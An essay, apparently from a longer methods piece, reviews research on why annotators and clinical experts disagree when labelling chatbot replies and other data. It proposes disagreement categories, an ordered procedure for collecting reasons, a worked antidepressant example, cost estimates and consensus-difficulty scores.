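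So the researchers largely saw the same things in the same pairs. But they inferred the causes of disagreement instead of asking the raters. They could see that one reply had 356 words, but not whether any rater disliked its length. They also looked for causes only in pairs the raters disagreed on. If replies differ in length just as often when raters agree on which is better, length doesn't explain much of the disagreement.

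The errors category covers faults in the replies, not mistakes by annotators. A rater who overlooks a false statement has made an annotation error, but one who notices it and considers it minor has not. Both cases fall under this category, and no category covers a rater who misreads a good reply. The figures of 14% and 24% are therefore not estimates of how often raters make mistakes. The high figures for style make it plausible that most disagreement reflects preferences rather than annotator error, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, but their list of categories can't establish this.

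### Lists for other tasks

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, studied a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten categories, which fall into three classes: uncertainty about what the sentences mean, gaps in the guidelines, and habits of the annotators. One annotator developed the list on 400 items. A second annotator then joined, and the two labelled another 110 items with an agreement of 0.69 (Krippendorff's alpha with MASI distance). The second batch required no new categories, which suggests that the list is fairly complete for this task.

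Jiang and de Marneffe also point out that the same split can mean two different things. In one item, a speaker calls something absurd and Sir James nods. When 100 people were asked whether it follows that Sir James thinks it absurd, 63 said yes and 35 said the text didn't settle it. They may all have judged this likely but uncertain, in which case each was roughly 63% confident. In other items, people read a sentence differently, for instance because they have different moments in time in mind. Each may be quite sure of the answer under their own reading, so the vote share doesn't measure anyone's confidence. Jiang and de Marneffe left it to later work to check this by asking people how sure they were.

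Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, studied tweets that five crowdworkers had labelled as offensive or not. A linguist assigned a main cause of disagreement to 2,574 tweets with split votes, attributing 66% to subjectivity, 20% to ambiguity, 14% to missing information and 0.5% to sloppy annotation. On a sample of 200 tweets, the linguist's agreement with a second linguist was κ = 0.591.

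The split between subjectivity and sloppiness is hard to trust. The researchers inferred one type of subjectivity, personal bias, from a tweet's topic, reasoning that bias is likely when the topic is divisive. A careless label on a tweet about Donald Trump would therefore look like bias, and carelessness would show only when a label was obviously wrong. However, the dataset had strict quality control, so carelessness may really have been rare.

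Experts may disagree because they lack information they would have in practice. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two human rights lawyers to mark the facts relevant to each alleged violation in 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Agreement was weak, with a mean kappa of 0.24. The researchers worked with the lawyers to list causes of disagreement, then tested parts of the list using measurable proxies. As they expected, the lawyers agreed less when the court's database had omitted an allegation, and when the allegation concerned the right to a fair trial, which has many sub-parts that the data did not distinguish. Mean kappa was between 0.09 and 0.15 in such cases and between 0.26 and 0.28 in the others.

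The stand-ins for legal uncertainty and subjectivity did not lower agreement. The lawyers agreed more about which facts mattered when they predicted different outcomes. They told the researchers that they may have picked out the same facts but interpreted them differently. A category can therefore be a plausible cause of disagreement without being an established one.

The other four lists date from 2026. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen) classifies disagreements about what Reddit comments imply, with the annotators reviewing their own answers. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues) classifies oncologists' disagreements about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues) examines judgments of whether chatbot output is safe. *Beyond Consensus*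 (Xu and Jurgens) draws a general scheme from a survey of more than 120 works.

Oesterling and colleagues give a remedy for each of their categories. For most of the other lists, the remedies in the last column of the table follow from the category definitions.

| Source | What people labelled | Categories | How the researchers derived them | What the categories suggest doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
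| Zhang and colleagues | Pairs of chatbot replies | Underspecification; style; refusals; errors | They read contested pairs | Clarify the prompt; keep the votes on style; set a policy on refusals; check the facts |
| Jiang and de Marneffe | Whether one sentence follows from another | Uncertain meaning (word meaning, implicature, presupposition, probable inference, typos and fragments); gaps in the guidelines (what a phrase refers to, what time is meant, questions); annotator habits (ignoring small additions, relying on shared words) | They adapted an earlier three-part theory of annotation and refined it on 400 items | Keep the spread of answers; amend the guidelines; train the annotators |
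| Sandri and colleagues | Offensive tweets | Sloppy annotation (noise); ambiguity (analogy, false assertion, rhetorical question, sarcasm, word play, reported speech); missing information (non-standard language, no context, incomplete text); subjectivity (personal bias, swearing, threats) | They extended earlier lists with examples from existing data | Remove the label; keep both readings; add context; keep the votes |
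| Xu and colleagues | Facts relevant to human rights cases | Genuine ambiguity; flaws in how the text was produced; missing context; noise; subjectivity; change over time | They merged earlier lists and revised the result with the lawyers | Keep both readings; tidy the text; add context; correct the label; keep the votes; date the label |
| Schouten and colleagues | What Reddit comments imply | Error; orthogonal (the answers are all correct); conditional (an earlier disagreement caused this one); subjective; disjunct (none of these) | They designed it to review disagreements in their own data | Correct it; accept all the answers; go back to the earlier question; keep the votes; leave it open |
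| Moll and colleagues | Answers to questions about myeloma patients | Interchangeable answers; clinically insignificant; clinically significant; ambiguous question or evidence; different levels of detail | They defined rules for a senior haematologist to apply | Accept either; correct the record; review with care; rewrite or drop the question; specify the level of detail |
| Oesterling and colleagues | Whether chatbot output is safe | Operational failure (misunderstanding or botching the task); policy ambiguity; value pluralism | They drew on earlier research on disagreement | Improve training and quality control; clarify the policy; deliberate about how to include different views |
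| Xu and Jurgens | Language data in general | Data (poor quality, ambiguity, no single truth); task (wording, interface, rating scale, working conditions); annotators (individual identity, group identity, inconsistency) | They surveyed the literature | Fix the items; redesign the task; study or model the annotators |

Similar categories in different lists can call for different fixes. Xu and colleagues, for example, match "underspecification in the guidelines" from the sentence task with "missing information" from the tweets, and place both under missing context. But to fix a gap in the guidelines, a developer has to change a rule that affects many items, while a tweet that makes no sense on its own only needs the rest of the thread added.

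A category's name can also imply how to handle the disagreement. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) renames Jiang and de Marneffe's "uncertainty in sentence meaning" as "ambiguity", and treats the competing answers as interpretations that a model should learn together. "Uncertainty" more readily suggests that one answer is right and that annotators could find it if they knew more.

### What makes a category useful

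Causes of disagreement should have separate categories only when the developer would handle the items differently. A developer would probably treat sarcasm and word play alike, so they can share one category, with both given as examples in the instructions. Zhang and colleagues' four causes under response style could also be merged, unless the product lets users choose the length of its replies, in which case verbosity needs its own category. Their errors class needs to be split in two, because a rater who missed a false statement should look again, while a rater who saw it and thought it minor has a view worth keeping.

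Coders also need to be able to choose more than one category. Jiang and de Marneffe did so for about 15% of the items in their first batch for which they found a cause, and Sandri and colleagues did so for about 40% of tweets. When the causes call for different remedies, it makes sense to start with the causes that are easiest to fix. If a pair involves both a misreading and a difference in values, correcting the misreading first shows how much disagreement remains to be explained by values.

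"Cannot tell" has to be an option as well. Without it, coders will put puzzling items in whichever category is vaguest, often subjectivity, and that category will seem more common than it is. Some splits may have no cause that anyone could find in the item. Jiang and de Marneffe drew their first batch of 400 items from those on which exactly three of five original annotators had agreed, and for 11 of them they could find no reason for the disagreement. When 100 new people labelled those 11 items, an average of 84 chose the same answer. Even if 84% of all readers would choose one answer, a group of five will split 3 to 2 about 15% of the time.

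Experts can also give different answers without disagreeing. Moll and colleagues had two of four oncologists answer each of 500 questions from patients' records. In 143 cases, a senior haematologist had to review the answers before the question could go into the dataset. In 39.2% of these, the two oncologists had given equivalent answers in different words. This can happen when experts write out an answer or a reason, but not when they choose A or B. Someone should check for equivalent answers before assigning a cause.

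The cause of a disagreement and its seriousness belong in separate fields. The myeloma study shows why a developer might want to record seriousness. An AI system made errors on 12.2% of the questions, and the oncologists disagreed on 13.6%, excluding cases such as equivalent answers and ambiguous questions. The rates were similar, but 57.8% of the system's errors were clinically significant, compared with 18.8% of the oncologists' disagreements.

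But Moll and colleagues put cause and seriousness in the same list. They define a disagreement as clinically insignificant if one oncologist made an error or omission that would not alter a decision, which covers both why the two differed and how much it mattered. A disagreement is clinically significant if the two reached conclusions with different implications for treatment, whatever the reason. Clinically insignificant disagreements made up 36.4% of the reviewed cases, and clinically significant ones made up 8.4%, or 12 cases. Ambiguous questions or evidence made up 7.0%, differences in detail 3.5%, and cases where one oncologist had declined to answer 5.6%. The 12 clinically significant disagreements are the most important in the dataset, but the categories don't show whether someone missed a document or the two oncologists judged the same evidence differently. An ambiguous question could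 have serious consequences too, but a haematologist who had to choose one category could not record both facts.

### A minimal set for the clinicians

A developer could start with six categories and "cannot tell":

| Category | How to recognise it | What to do | Version of the antidepressant example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation error | The expert would withdraw the answer on a second look | Correct the answer and recount | Two clinicians read "do not stop suddenly" as "do not stop" |
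| Underspecification | A fact missing from the request would settle the matter | Add the fact and vote again, or write a reply that asks for it | The user never gave the dose |
| Guideline ambiguity | The rules allow two readings, and the experts would accept either as the rule | Choose one, then relabel the items it affects | The rules ask for the "more helpful" reply, but not whether that means helpful to this user or to a typical one |
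| Missing expertise or evidence | A specialist or a reliable source would settle the matter | Consult one. If nobody knows the answer, keep the votes | Two clinicians rarely prescribe this drug and don't know how severe withdrawal can be |
| Taste | The experts differ only about style | Keep the votes, or let users choose | Both replies give the same advice, and two clinicians prefer the shorter one |
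| Value disagreement | The experts share the facts, the item and the rules but weigh what matters differently | Keep the votes. If the product needs one policy, someone accountable should choose it | Three clinicians put caution first, and two put engagement first |
| Cannot tell | The available evidence doesn't favour any cause | Keep the votes, and review the list if this happens often | The two clinicians who chose B have left the project and gave no reasons |

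Zhang and colleagues' list has no category for missing expertise, perhaps because their raters were crowdworkers answering everyday questions. A panel of specialists needs one, since a psychiatrist and a family doctor may know different things about the same drug. Missing expertise differs from underspecification because another specialist can supply the missing fact. A pharmacist can explain the withdrawal effects, but only the user can supply the dose. If the research itself is unsettled, the disagreement fairly reflects the profession's uncertainty, and consulting another specialist may only add another opinion.

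Taste and value disagreements are the most obvious categories to merge, because the developer usually keeps the votes in both cases. They can be worth separating because a developer can let each user choose short or long replies with little risk, but can't so easily let each user decide how cautious a chatbot should be about prescription drugs. A developer who would treat both the same way should merge them.

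The set leaves out change over time, which Xu and colleagues include because courts revise their interpretation of the law. Medical guidelines change too, but the developer can store the date of each vote and the version of the guidelines in force, so the experts don't need to choose a category for it.

Suppose one of the two clinicians who chose B misread reply A, and the other put engagement first. The developer records each cause with the vote it explains. After the mistaken vote is corrected, the count is 4 to 1 for A. The majority label is still A, but the soft label rises from 60% to 80%, and the remaining disagreement is about values. In a separate field, someone records whether the choice between the replies could affect the user's health, which doesn't depend on whether a clinician chose B by mistake or on principle.

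### Where ambiguity ends and values begin

The least clear boundary in this set is between guideline ambiguity and value disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues use a similar distinction and acknowledge that it is often blurry, because clarifying a policy can require a value judgment. Their example is a rule that output should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but any clearer version would favour some people's understanding of those ideals over others'.

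The same thing can happen if the developer settles the antidepressant pair with a rule that caution comes first. The next vote could well be 5 to 0, even if two clinicians think the rule is wrong. Almost any disagreement about values can look like a gap in the guidelines to someone with the power to write them. More agreement after a rewrite shows only that people can apply the same rule, so the original disagreement may still have been about more than wording.

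The opposite mistake is also possible. Jafari and colleagues describe their psychiatrists' disagreement as normative, but the gap in their rubric may explain part of the dispute about boundaries.

Kraus and Kroll argue that, for truly subjective tasks, no set of rules can define the concept completely without losing touch with how people use it in practice, and that rules that are too rigid distort people's judgments. If they are right, some gaps in the rules should stay open even when everyone can see them. The developer would then keep the votes, as with a value disagreement, even if the annotators' values don't conflict.

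One way to tell guideline ambiguity from value disagreement is to ask the experts about the rule instead of the replies. Before choosing a rule, the developer shows them both candidates and asks whether they could accept either. If they all regard the choice as a convention, like whether to penalise spelling mistakes, it is guideline ambiguity. If some think one rule would harm users, it is value disagreement, even if they would follow that rule when told to. This is only a suggestion, and it can fail because an expert may not see what is wrong with a rule until a difficult case comes up, or may accept a bad rule to avoid an argument.

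When the answer is still unclear, the developer can record both categories. The developer should be more careful to avoid treating a value disagreement as ambiguity, because writing a rule and replacing the old votes would then remove the minority's view from the data. The opposite mistake leaves some avoidable noise, which the developer can still remove later by writing the rule. Storing the original votes along with any new ones is therefore safer, since the developer can then recover the 3 to 2 split even after a new rule has turned it into 5 to 0.

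## Collecting the categories from experts

After choosing a set of categories, a developer needs someone to assign them. Zhang et al. and Sandri et al. had people other than the raters read the disputed items and infer why the raters disagreed. The clinicians who chose A or B have better evidence about their own reasons, but their answers will depend on when the developer asks and what they have seen by then.

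### The steps in order

1. Each clinician compares the replies alone and votes.
2. Straight after voting, the clinician writes a sentence or two explaining the choice.
3. If the votes differ, each clinician sees the other votes and reasons, without names or job titles.
4. Each clinician rereads the item and keeps or changes the vote. Anyone who changes it says whether they had missed something or a colleague persuaded them.
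5. Each clinician privately chooses one or more categories for the split, or "cannot tell".
6. If the categories conflict, or someone's reason is unclear, the clinicians discuss the item in writing.
7. The developer stores the result alongside the original votes and reasons.

In the earlier case, one of the two clinicians who chose B misread reply A and the other put engagement first. The first writes at step 2 that A tells the user to stay on the drug. At step 3, this clinician sees that a colleague chose A because it warns against stopping *suddenly*, rereads the reply and switches to A. The other clinician reads the same reasons and still prefers B.

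Step 4 separates votes changed to correct a mistake from votes changed because the clinician was persuaded. A clinician who says "I missed the word 'suddenly'" is correcting an annotation error, while one who says "the others have a point about the risk" has reconsidered a sincere judgment. If the developer records both as errors, mistakes will look more common than they are.

This order is a proposal, pieced together from studies that each tried only some of the steps.

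### What goes wrong in another order

If the clinicians see one another's votes before casting their own, some will defer. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) met this problem while designing a way for sleep technologists to settle disputes. They first put three technologists in a room and recorded 106 minutes of discussion, which sometimes favoured the most dominant member or the one who seemed most expert. Jokes about people's grading styles also distracted the group. A video call with the same three had similar problems. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* also mentions vocal leaders and confirmation bias as known hazards of expert panels.

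Hiding names removes some of the pressure to agree with the majority, but a clinician still knows when four colleagues have outvoted them. Only the votes that experts cast before seeing the count are certain to be unaffected by it.

Clinicians who give their reasons late may invent them. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision, and may rationalise it afterwards. Writing the reason immediately doesn't prevent this, since a person can rationalise a gut feeling within seconds, but it does stop clinicians from borrowing a colleague's argument, and it preserves evidence of misreadings. The reason "A tells the user to stay on the drug", for example, is false, and anyone can check it against the reply. A day later, the same clinician might have noticed the word "suddenly" and defended B on other grounds.

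If clinicians choose a category before misreadings can be corrected, one who misread A may honestly choose value disagreement, believing that the others want to keep the user on the drug. If they discuss their disagreement before choosing, they may report an explanation they negotiated. The panel may also reach a false consensus, in which someone stops objecting without changing their mind.

### Settling disputes in writing

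Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues used text and pseudonyms in their final system. They recruited 36 sleep technologists and divided them at random into 12 panels of three. Each panel was given one patient's overnight recording, cut into 30-second windows. Every member independently assigned each window to one of five stages, such as wakefulness or REM sleep. Members of the same panel disagreed about 4,543 of the 10,349 windows (44%).

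The members then took turns. Each went through all the panel's disputed windows, saw the latest votes and any reasons given so far, and voted again. They had to cite at least one of 36 rules from the scoring guidelines and say how far the recording met its conditions, and they could add a comment. After every member had taken one turn, the panels had agreed on 2,876 of the disputed windows, and 1,667 (37%) remained unresolved.

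These figures don't show how many of the agreements came from corrected mistakes, persuasion or giving in. The study had no comparison group that reviewed its votes without seeing anyone else's. The 37% also depends on the rule that each person got one turn, because the first person to review never saw the reasons that the other two wrote later. Still, the review did more than remove random slips. Those would tend to cancel out, but the share of sleep that the panels classified as REM fell significantly, with changes in individual recordings ranging from −7.5% to +1.4%.

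Schaekermann and colleagues found that the experts' reasons were better predictors of which disputes would persist than their backgrounds or display settings. The strongest predictor was that some members cited slow brain waves and others did not. This partly follows from the definition of deep sleep, which is based on slow waves, so someone who votes for deep sleep will cite them and someone who votes for a lighter stage usually won't. The experts also gave reasons only during the review, after seeing the votes. The reasons can help a developer find the rule in dispute, but they are weak evidence about what led to the first votes.

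In an earlier study, *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) asked raters directly for the causes of disagreement. They recruited 316 crowdworkers, who were not experts, for two tasks. One was to decide whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic, and the other whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. Workers first labelled items alone and predicted whether others would agree. Those who expected disagreement chose from six possible causes, including missing context, a fuzzy definition and personal taste. The researchers then formed groups of three with one dissenter each. After two rounds of text chat, every worker privately chose a final label or "irresolvable", and again selected causes.

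Workers reported different causes after discussion. On the task about places, the share who named missing context fell from 49% to 24%, and on the sarcasm task, the share who named contradictory evidence fell from 43% to 23%. Discussion may not have caused the change, because the workers were predicting other people's answers the first time and explaining an actual dispute the second time. But if a developer asks only once, the timing will probably affect the categories.

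Groups were less likely to agree when more members blamed personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence, as we would expect if the categories were meaningful. However, workers chose the causes in the same session as their final labels, so a discussion that wasn't leading to agreement may have led them to call the item subjective.

On 25 sentences with known answers, workers in the study were significantly more accurate after discussing the item than before. There was no detectable improvement in two small comparison groups, one of 26 workers who saw the votes but had no discussion and one of 24 who only took a second look. With so few workers, a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Still, the results give some support for showing clinicians the reasons at step 3 as well as the count.

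The researchers offered a bonus of 50 cents per disputed item if everyone in the group chose the expert answer, which gave a lone dissenter a reason to give in. Even so, only about half of the groups that began two against one agreed on the majority's label. A developer who wants to find real disagreements should pay clinicians the same whether or not they agree.

### Three annotators and 47 comments

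Schouten and colleagues used a procedure closer to the seven steps when they built ToxiREX, a dataset of Reddit comments. Three expert annotators labelled the English part. When they thought a comment had a toxic implication, they described the implication in their own words, then answered questions about who it concerned, whether it was positive or negative, what kind of claim it made and what time it referred to. Software turned the answers into a summary sentence, such as "Belgian police had negative behavior".

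The annotators analysed their disagreements in three stages. First, they reviewed their own answers alongside the others', corrected any mistakes, and gave each remaining disagreement a category. Second, they combined these choices into one category per question, partly by majority vote and partly by discussion. Third, they compared the corrected summary sentences and chose a category for the whole proposition, because a disagreement over one question often made sense only in light of the others. If this changed their understanding of a disagreement, they revised that question's category.

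| What the annotators had to identify | Identical answers at first | After correcting errors | After also counting compatible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the implication is about | 68% | 74% | 85% |
| Positive, neutral or negative | 55% | 77% | 79% |
| A situation, a quality or a behaviour | 38% | 49% | 72% |
| Past, present or future | 34% | 38% | 77% |
| The whole proposition | 4% | 11% | 43% |

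Exact agreement on individual questions ranged from 34% to 82% at first and was at least 72% at the end. The reason for the rise varied by question. Errors explained most of it for positive and negative, and compatible answers explained most of it for time. For example, one comment linked the growth of political Islam in Turkey to talk of an earthquake as divine punishment. One annotator recorded harm to Muslim Turks, and two recorded bad behaviour by President Erdoğan or his government. These answers are compatible because they describe different parts of what the comment implies.

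Agreeing on a whole proposition is harder because every part has to match. After the same adjustments, the annotators still disagreed on 57% of propositions. For 36% of all propositions, the remaining disagreement came only from interpretations that the annotators accepted as valid. The other 21% included at least one disagreement they could not explain with any of their categories.

Schouten and colleagues conclude that many apparent disagreements were not real. This is plausible for the comments they examined, but they examined only 47 of 499. They kept only comments on which all three annotators agreed on the first four questions, including whether the comment might be toxic and whether it had a toxic implication. This excluded disagreements about toxicity itself, on which Fleiss' kappa for the English comments was only 0.35. With 47 comments, the 72% figure has a margin of error of about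 13 points.

The annotators also judged their own disputes. They could correct an answer after seeing that two colleagues had chosen a different one, so some of the "errors" may have been concessions. It is also easier to call a colleague's answer compatible than to call it wrong. An outsider could have checked a sample, using the description each annotator had written before seeing anyone else's answers.

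### Inferring the cause from the labels

Oesterling and colleagues try to identify why raters disagree without asking them. Their Annotator Policy Models are small models, one per rater, that predict which texts the rater will call unsafe. They compare the patterns in different raters' labels to try to find out whether a disagreement comes from operational failure, policy ambiguity or value pluralism.

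To build the models, the researchers asked GPT-4o to list safety-related words and phrases in a large dataset of chatbot exchanges. They merged similar ones into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition", and used text embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, to mark about ten concepts in each text. They then fitted a simple model to each rater's labels. One version gives every concept a weight of zero or more and adds up the weights. The other learns rules of the form "unsafe if the text contains X and Y, or Z". Both classify a text as safe unless it contains evidence of harm.

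The researchers ran three tests, using AI models as the raters:

- **Prediction.** On texts the small models had not seen, they matched the AI raters' labels 71% to 83% of the time. The rule version caught between 47% and 78% of the texts that the rater had called unsafe.
- **Known differences.** The researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe when playing "Alice" and drugs as safe when playing "Bob". The model fitted to Alice's labels relied on drug concepts and Bob's on weapon concepts, as they should have.
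- **Edited texts.** GPT-4o rewrote unsafe texts to remove the concepts that a small model had relied on. The original rater's new label matched the small model's prediction for most edited texts. Some edits only added a disclaimer.

They then applied the method to human raters, using labels from 123 people who were asked to judge the chatbot's replies in a set of 350 conversations. The researchers compared each person's rules with rules learned from expert labels. Some raters called conversations unsafe when the *user* had said something harmful, even if the reply was fine, and the researchers classed this as operational failure. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject or asked a follow-up question. The researchers classed this as policy ambiguity, because the instructions didn't make clear whether such replies were safe.

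For value pluralism, they compared demographic groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly, then changed the subject. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters more often accepted it. But a difference between age groups could also arise because they read the instructions differently.

The software finds the rules, but a person still has to interpret them. A rater who objects to follow-up questions may have found a gap in the policy, or may believe on principle that a chatbot should end such conversations. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what raters disagree about but not why.

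The method also needs many labels from each person, and it finds only habits, such as a clinician's consistent preference for engagement over caution. It would miss a clinician's misreading of a single reply. A developer could use it to choose what to ask the clinicians about, or to check whether their stated reasons fit how they usually vote, but not to fill in the category for one item.

### A completed record

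For the antidepressant pair, the seven steps could produce this record. The prompt states the dose.

| Clinician | First vote | Reason written at once | Second vote | Category the clinician chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | A | The user should see the prescriber before changing anything | A | Value disagreement |
| P2 | A | B describes steps that the user might try alone | A | Value disagreement; guideline ambiguity |
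| P3 | A | A warns against stopping suddenly, so it is the safer reply | A | Value disagreement |
| P4 | B | A tells the user to stay on the drug | A (missed "suddenly") | Annotation error, for P4's own first vote |
| P5 | B | B takes the user's reasons seriously | B | Value disagreement |

| Field for the whole item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Votes | 3 to 2 for A at first, 4 to 1 for A after correction |
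| Categories for the remaining split | Value disagreement (P1, P2, P3, P5); guideline ambiguity (P2) |
| Who assigned the categories | The clinicians, privately, before discussion |
| Discussion | P2 asked whether "more helpful" includes safety. No vote changed |
| Difficulty | Clinicians' own ratings from 1 to 5: 2, 3, 2, 2, 4. Any calculated score goes here with the name of its formula |
| Could the choice affect the user's health? | Yes, according to P1 |
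| Guidelines | Version 1.2, with the dates of both votes |

The developer doesn't take a majority vote on the categories because a vote would discard P2's point about the guidelines. If version 1.3 later defines "more helpful" to include safety, the developer can use the version field to find the items that need another vote.

In *The Judgment Paradox*, Phan (2026) proposes a similar format called the Rich Annotation Object, but says it is untested. Experts vote independently, name the main consideration behind the vote, such as safety or tone, and give a confidence level and a justification. They then review every colleague's answer without seeing names or credentials. The format also includes seven types of disagreement and a consensus difficulty score between 0 and 1.

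Phan has reviewers say separately whether they accept a colleague's reasoning and whether they accept the verdict, with "cannot evaluate" as a third option. In Phan's example, five psychiatrists split 3 to 2 over replies to a suicidal user. One who voted for the safety-first reply accepts a colleague's argument for building rapport but thinks the immediate risk outweighs it. Accepting the reasoning but not the verdict comes close to the definition of a value disagreement, and the two questions would be a useful addition to step 5.

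The proposed format has no field for a corrected vote, the person who chose each type of disagreement, or the version of the guidelines. It attaches the types to the item rather than to particular votes. In the antidepressant example, it could record that the item involved both noise and a difference of outlook, but not that the noise was P4's vote.

### Cost, contested items and privacy

Suppose a clinician costs $150 an hour, and needs four minutes to compare two replies, one minute to write a reason, and three minutes for steps 3 to 5. Suppose also that 39% of items are contested, as in MultiPref. These times are guesses, but they give an idea of the relative costs for a panel of five:

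| What the developer collects | Clinician time per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 20 minutes | $50 |
| Votes and reasons for every item, and steps 3 to 5 for contested ones | 31 minutes on average | $77 |
| Steps 1 to 5 for every item | 40 minutes | $100 |
| Votes, reasons and Phan's review of every colleague, at one minute per review | 45 minutes | $113 |

Phan's version is the most expensive because five people each review four colleagues and so write 20 reviews. But even the $77 version costs as much as collecting only votes on 54% more items, so the categories have to be worth more than votes on those additional items.

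Reasons can cost much less to collect if experts choose them from a list. The sleep technologists each received $112.50 for an estimated three hours, in which they made an average of 862 first votes and about 380 reviewed votes, or one decision every nine seconds. They could work this quickly because their guidelines already consisted of explicit rules. Chatbot developers rarely have guidelines as precise, and a list they write in advance may steer clinicians towards the reasons on it.

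Developers could also use stored reasons to train new annotators. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten non-specialist eye-care professionals received feedback on difficult cases. They understood the correct diagnoses better when the feedback included the experts' discussions than when it showed only their own mistakes.

Limiting the later steps to contested items saves the most money, but the developer has to define "contested". In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) had two raters score how far warmth replaced practical help in chatbot replies, from 0 to 3. The raters discussed a reply only if their scores were at least two points apart, and the researchers counted it as a failure if its average score was 2 or more. A reply scored 1 by one rater and 2 by the other therefore passed without discussion, with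 an average of 1.5, even though one rater thought it had failed. A better rule is to review any difference that could change how the developer uses the label. With five clinicians, this can include a 4 to 1 vote, since the dissenter may be the only one who noticed a problem.

The developer should collect reasons for every item, because it can't know that an item is contested until several people have voted. By then, it is too late to get an immediate reason from the first few, and asking the later ones for a reason would reveal that someone disagreed. The developer should also send a small random sample of unanimous items through the remaining steps, because all five clinicians can misread a reply in the same way. The sample would provide the comparison with uncontested items that Zhang and colleagues' list lacks.

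Extra work on contested items also gives clinicians a reason to vote as they expect their colleagues to. In their study of crowdworkers, Schaekermann and colleagues gave workers with few disputes more items to label, so that nobody could finish early by guessing the popular answer. Paying clinicians for their time would also remove most of the incentive.

The record is more sensitive than a vote count because it contains people's mistakes and their views on matters such as risk. Phan's format also stores each expert's credentials, years of experience, affiliation and specialisation, which together could identify someone in a small field even without a name. A developer can keep these details in a separate file with restricted access, use pseudonyms in the main record, and publish only broad descriptions such as "psychiatrist, more than ten years". The developer also needs to check the experts'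 reasons before releasing them, because clinicians may mention their workplace or a patient.

Leaving out the reasons doesn't fully protect anyone. If a pseudonym links hundreds of one person's votes, a method like Oesterling and colleagues' can estimate that person's views from the votes alone. Before clinicians start, the developer should tell them this and who will see their corrections. A clinician who expects an employer to count admitted errors has a good reason to report a misreading as a difference in values.

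## Scoring how hard it was to agree

A consensus difficulty score could measure at least four things: how widely the first votes spread, how much work agreement took, how much dissent remained afterwards, or how difficult the clinicians found the choice. The same item often scores differently on these four measures.

| Component | Formula or scale | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the first votes | Dissensus: 1 minus the largest share of votes. Entropy: −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of votes for each answer | Small panels, misreadings, tiredness |
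| Effort | Rounds until the panel agrees or stops; clinician-minutes; number of changed votes | Long items, interruptions, rules about when to discuss and when to stop |
| Dissent left afterwards | Dissensus or entropy of the final private votes | Pressure to conform, binding rulings, items lost along the way |
| Raters' own sense of difficulty | Mean of private ratings from 1 (easy) to 5 (hard), given straight after the first vote | Overconfidence, different habits in using the scale, unnoticed misreadings |

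### Spread of the first votes

Both formulas for spread appear in Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*. For a 3 to 2 vote, entropy is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.97 bits. Five raters can produce these values, among others:

| Votes | Dissensus | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.4 | 0.97 |
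| 3 to 1 to 1 | 0.4 | 1.37 |

The last two rows have the same dissensus because dissensus depends only on the most popular answer. Entropy also depends on how the remaining votes divide.

With five raters, either number is a rough estimate. Suppose 80% of all clinicians would choose A. A panel of five has a 33% chance of being unanimous, which scores 0, a 42% chance of splitting 4 to 1, which scores 0.72, and a 26% chance of splitting 3 to 2, which scores 0.97. The average score over many panels is 0.55, below the 0.72 that polling all clinicians would give, so small panels also make items look easier than they are.

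Tiredness can add to the spread. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* reports that one annotator's errors during training clustered towards the end of each set of items. If everyone works through the items in the same order, the last ones may look difficult only because the annotators were tired. Giving each clinician a different order distributes the effect across items.

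### Effort

Time is the simplest measure of effort, but some people are slower at everything. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, records the seconds between loading a video and submitting an answer, and analyses the logarithm of that time while allowing for repeated work by the same person. A developer can similarly take the log of a clinician's time on each item and subtract that clinician's average log time. A clinician who usually takes four minutes but spends eight on an item then scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69, as does a slower colleague who usually takes six and spends twelve.

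The number of rounds depends on the procedure. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two gum-disease specialists discussed the cases they had classified differently. They agreed on five and referred seven to a third specialist. This extra round ended in a binding ruling rather than an agreement, and the third specialist saw only case summaries, while the first two had seen full charts and X-rays.

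Many procedures don't measure how hard it was to settle small disagreements. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), three people rated how demanding test questions were on a scale from 0 to 5+. They discussed a question only if their ratings differed by two or more levels, and otherwise took a majority vote. The effort of settling a one-level difference is unknown, so a developer should record it as missing, not as zero.

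### Dissent left afterwards

Discussion usually reduces disagreement. After a consensus meeting described in *Clinically aligned artificial intelligence for glaucoma diagnosis*, the disagreement rate for glaucoma-related nerve damage fell from 39% to 23%. But disagreement can fall because people understand the images better, adopt a common rule, or give in.

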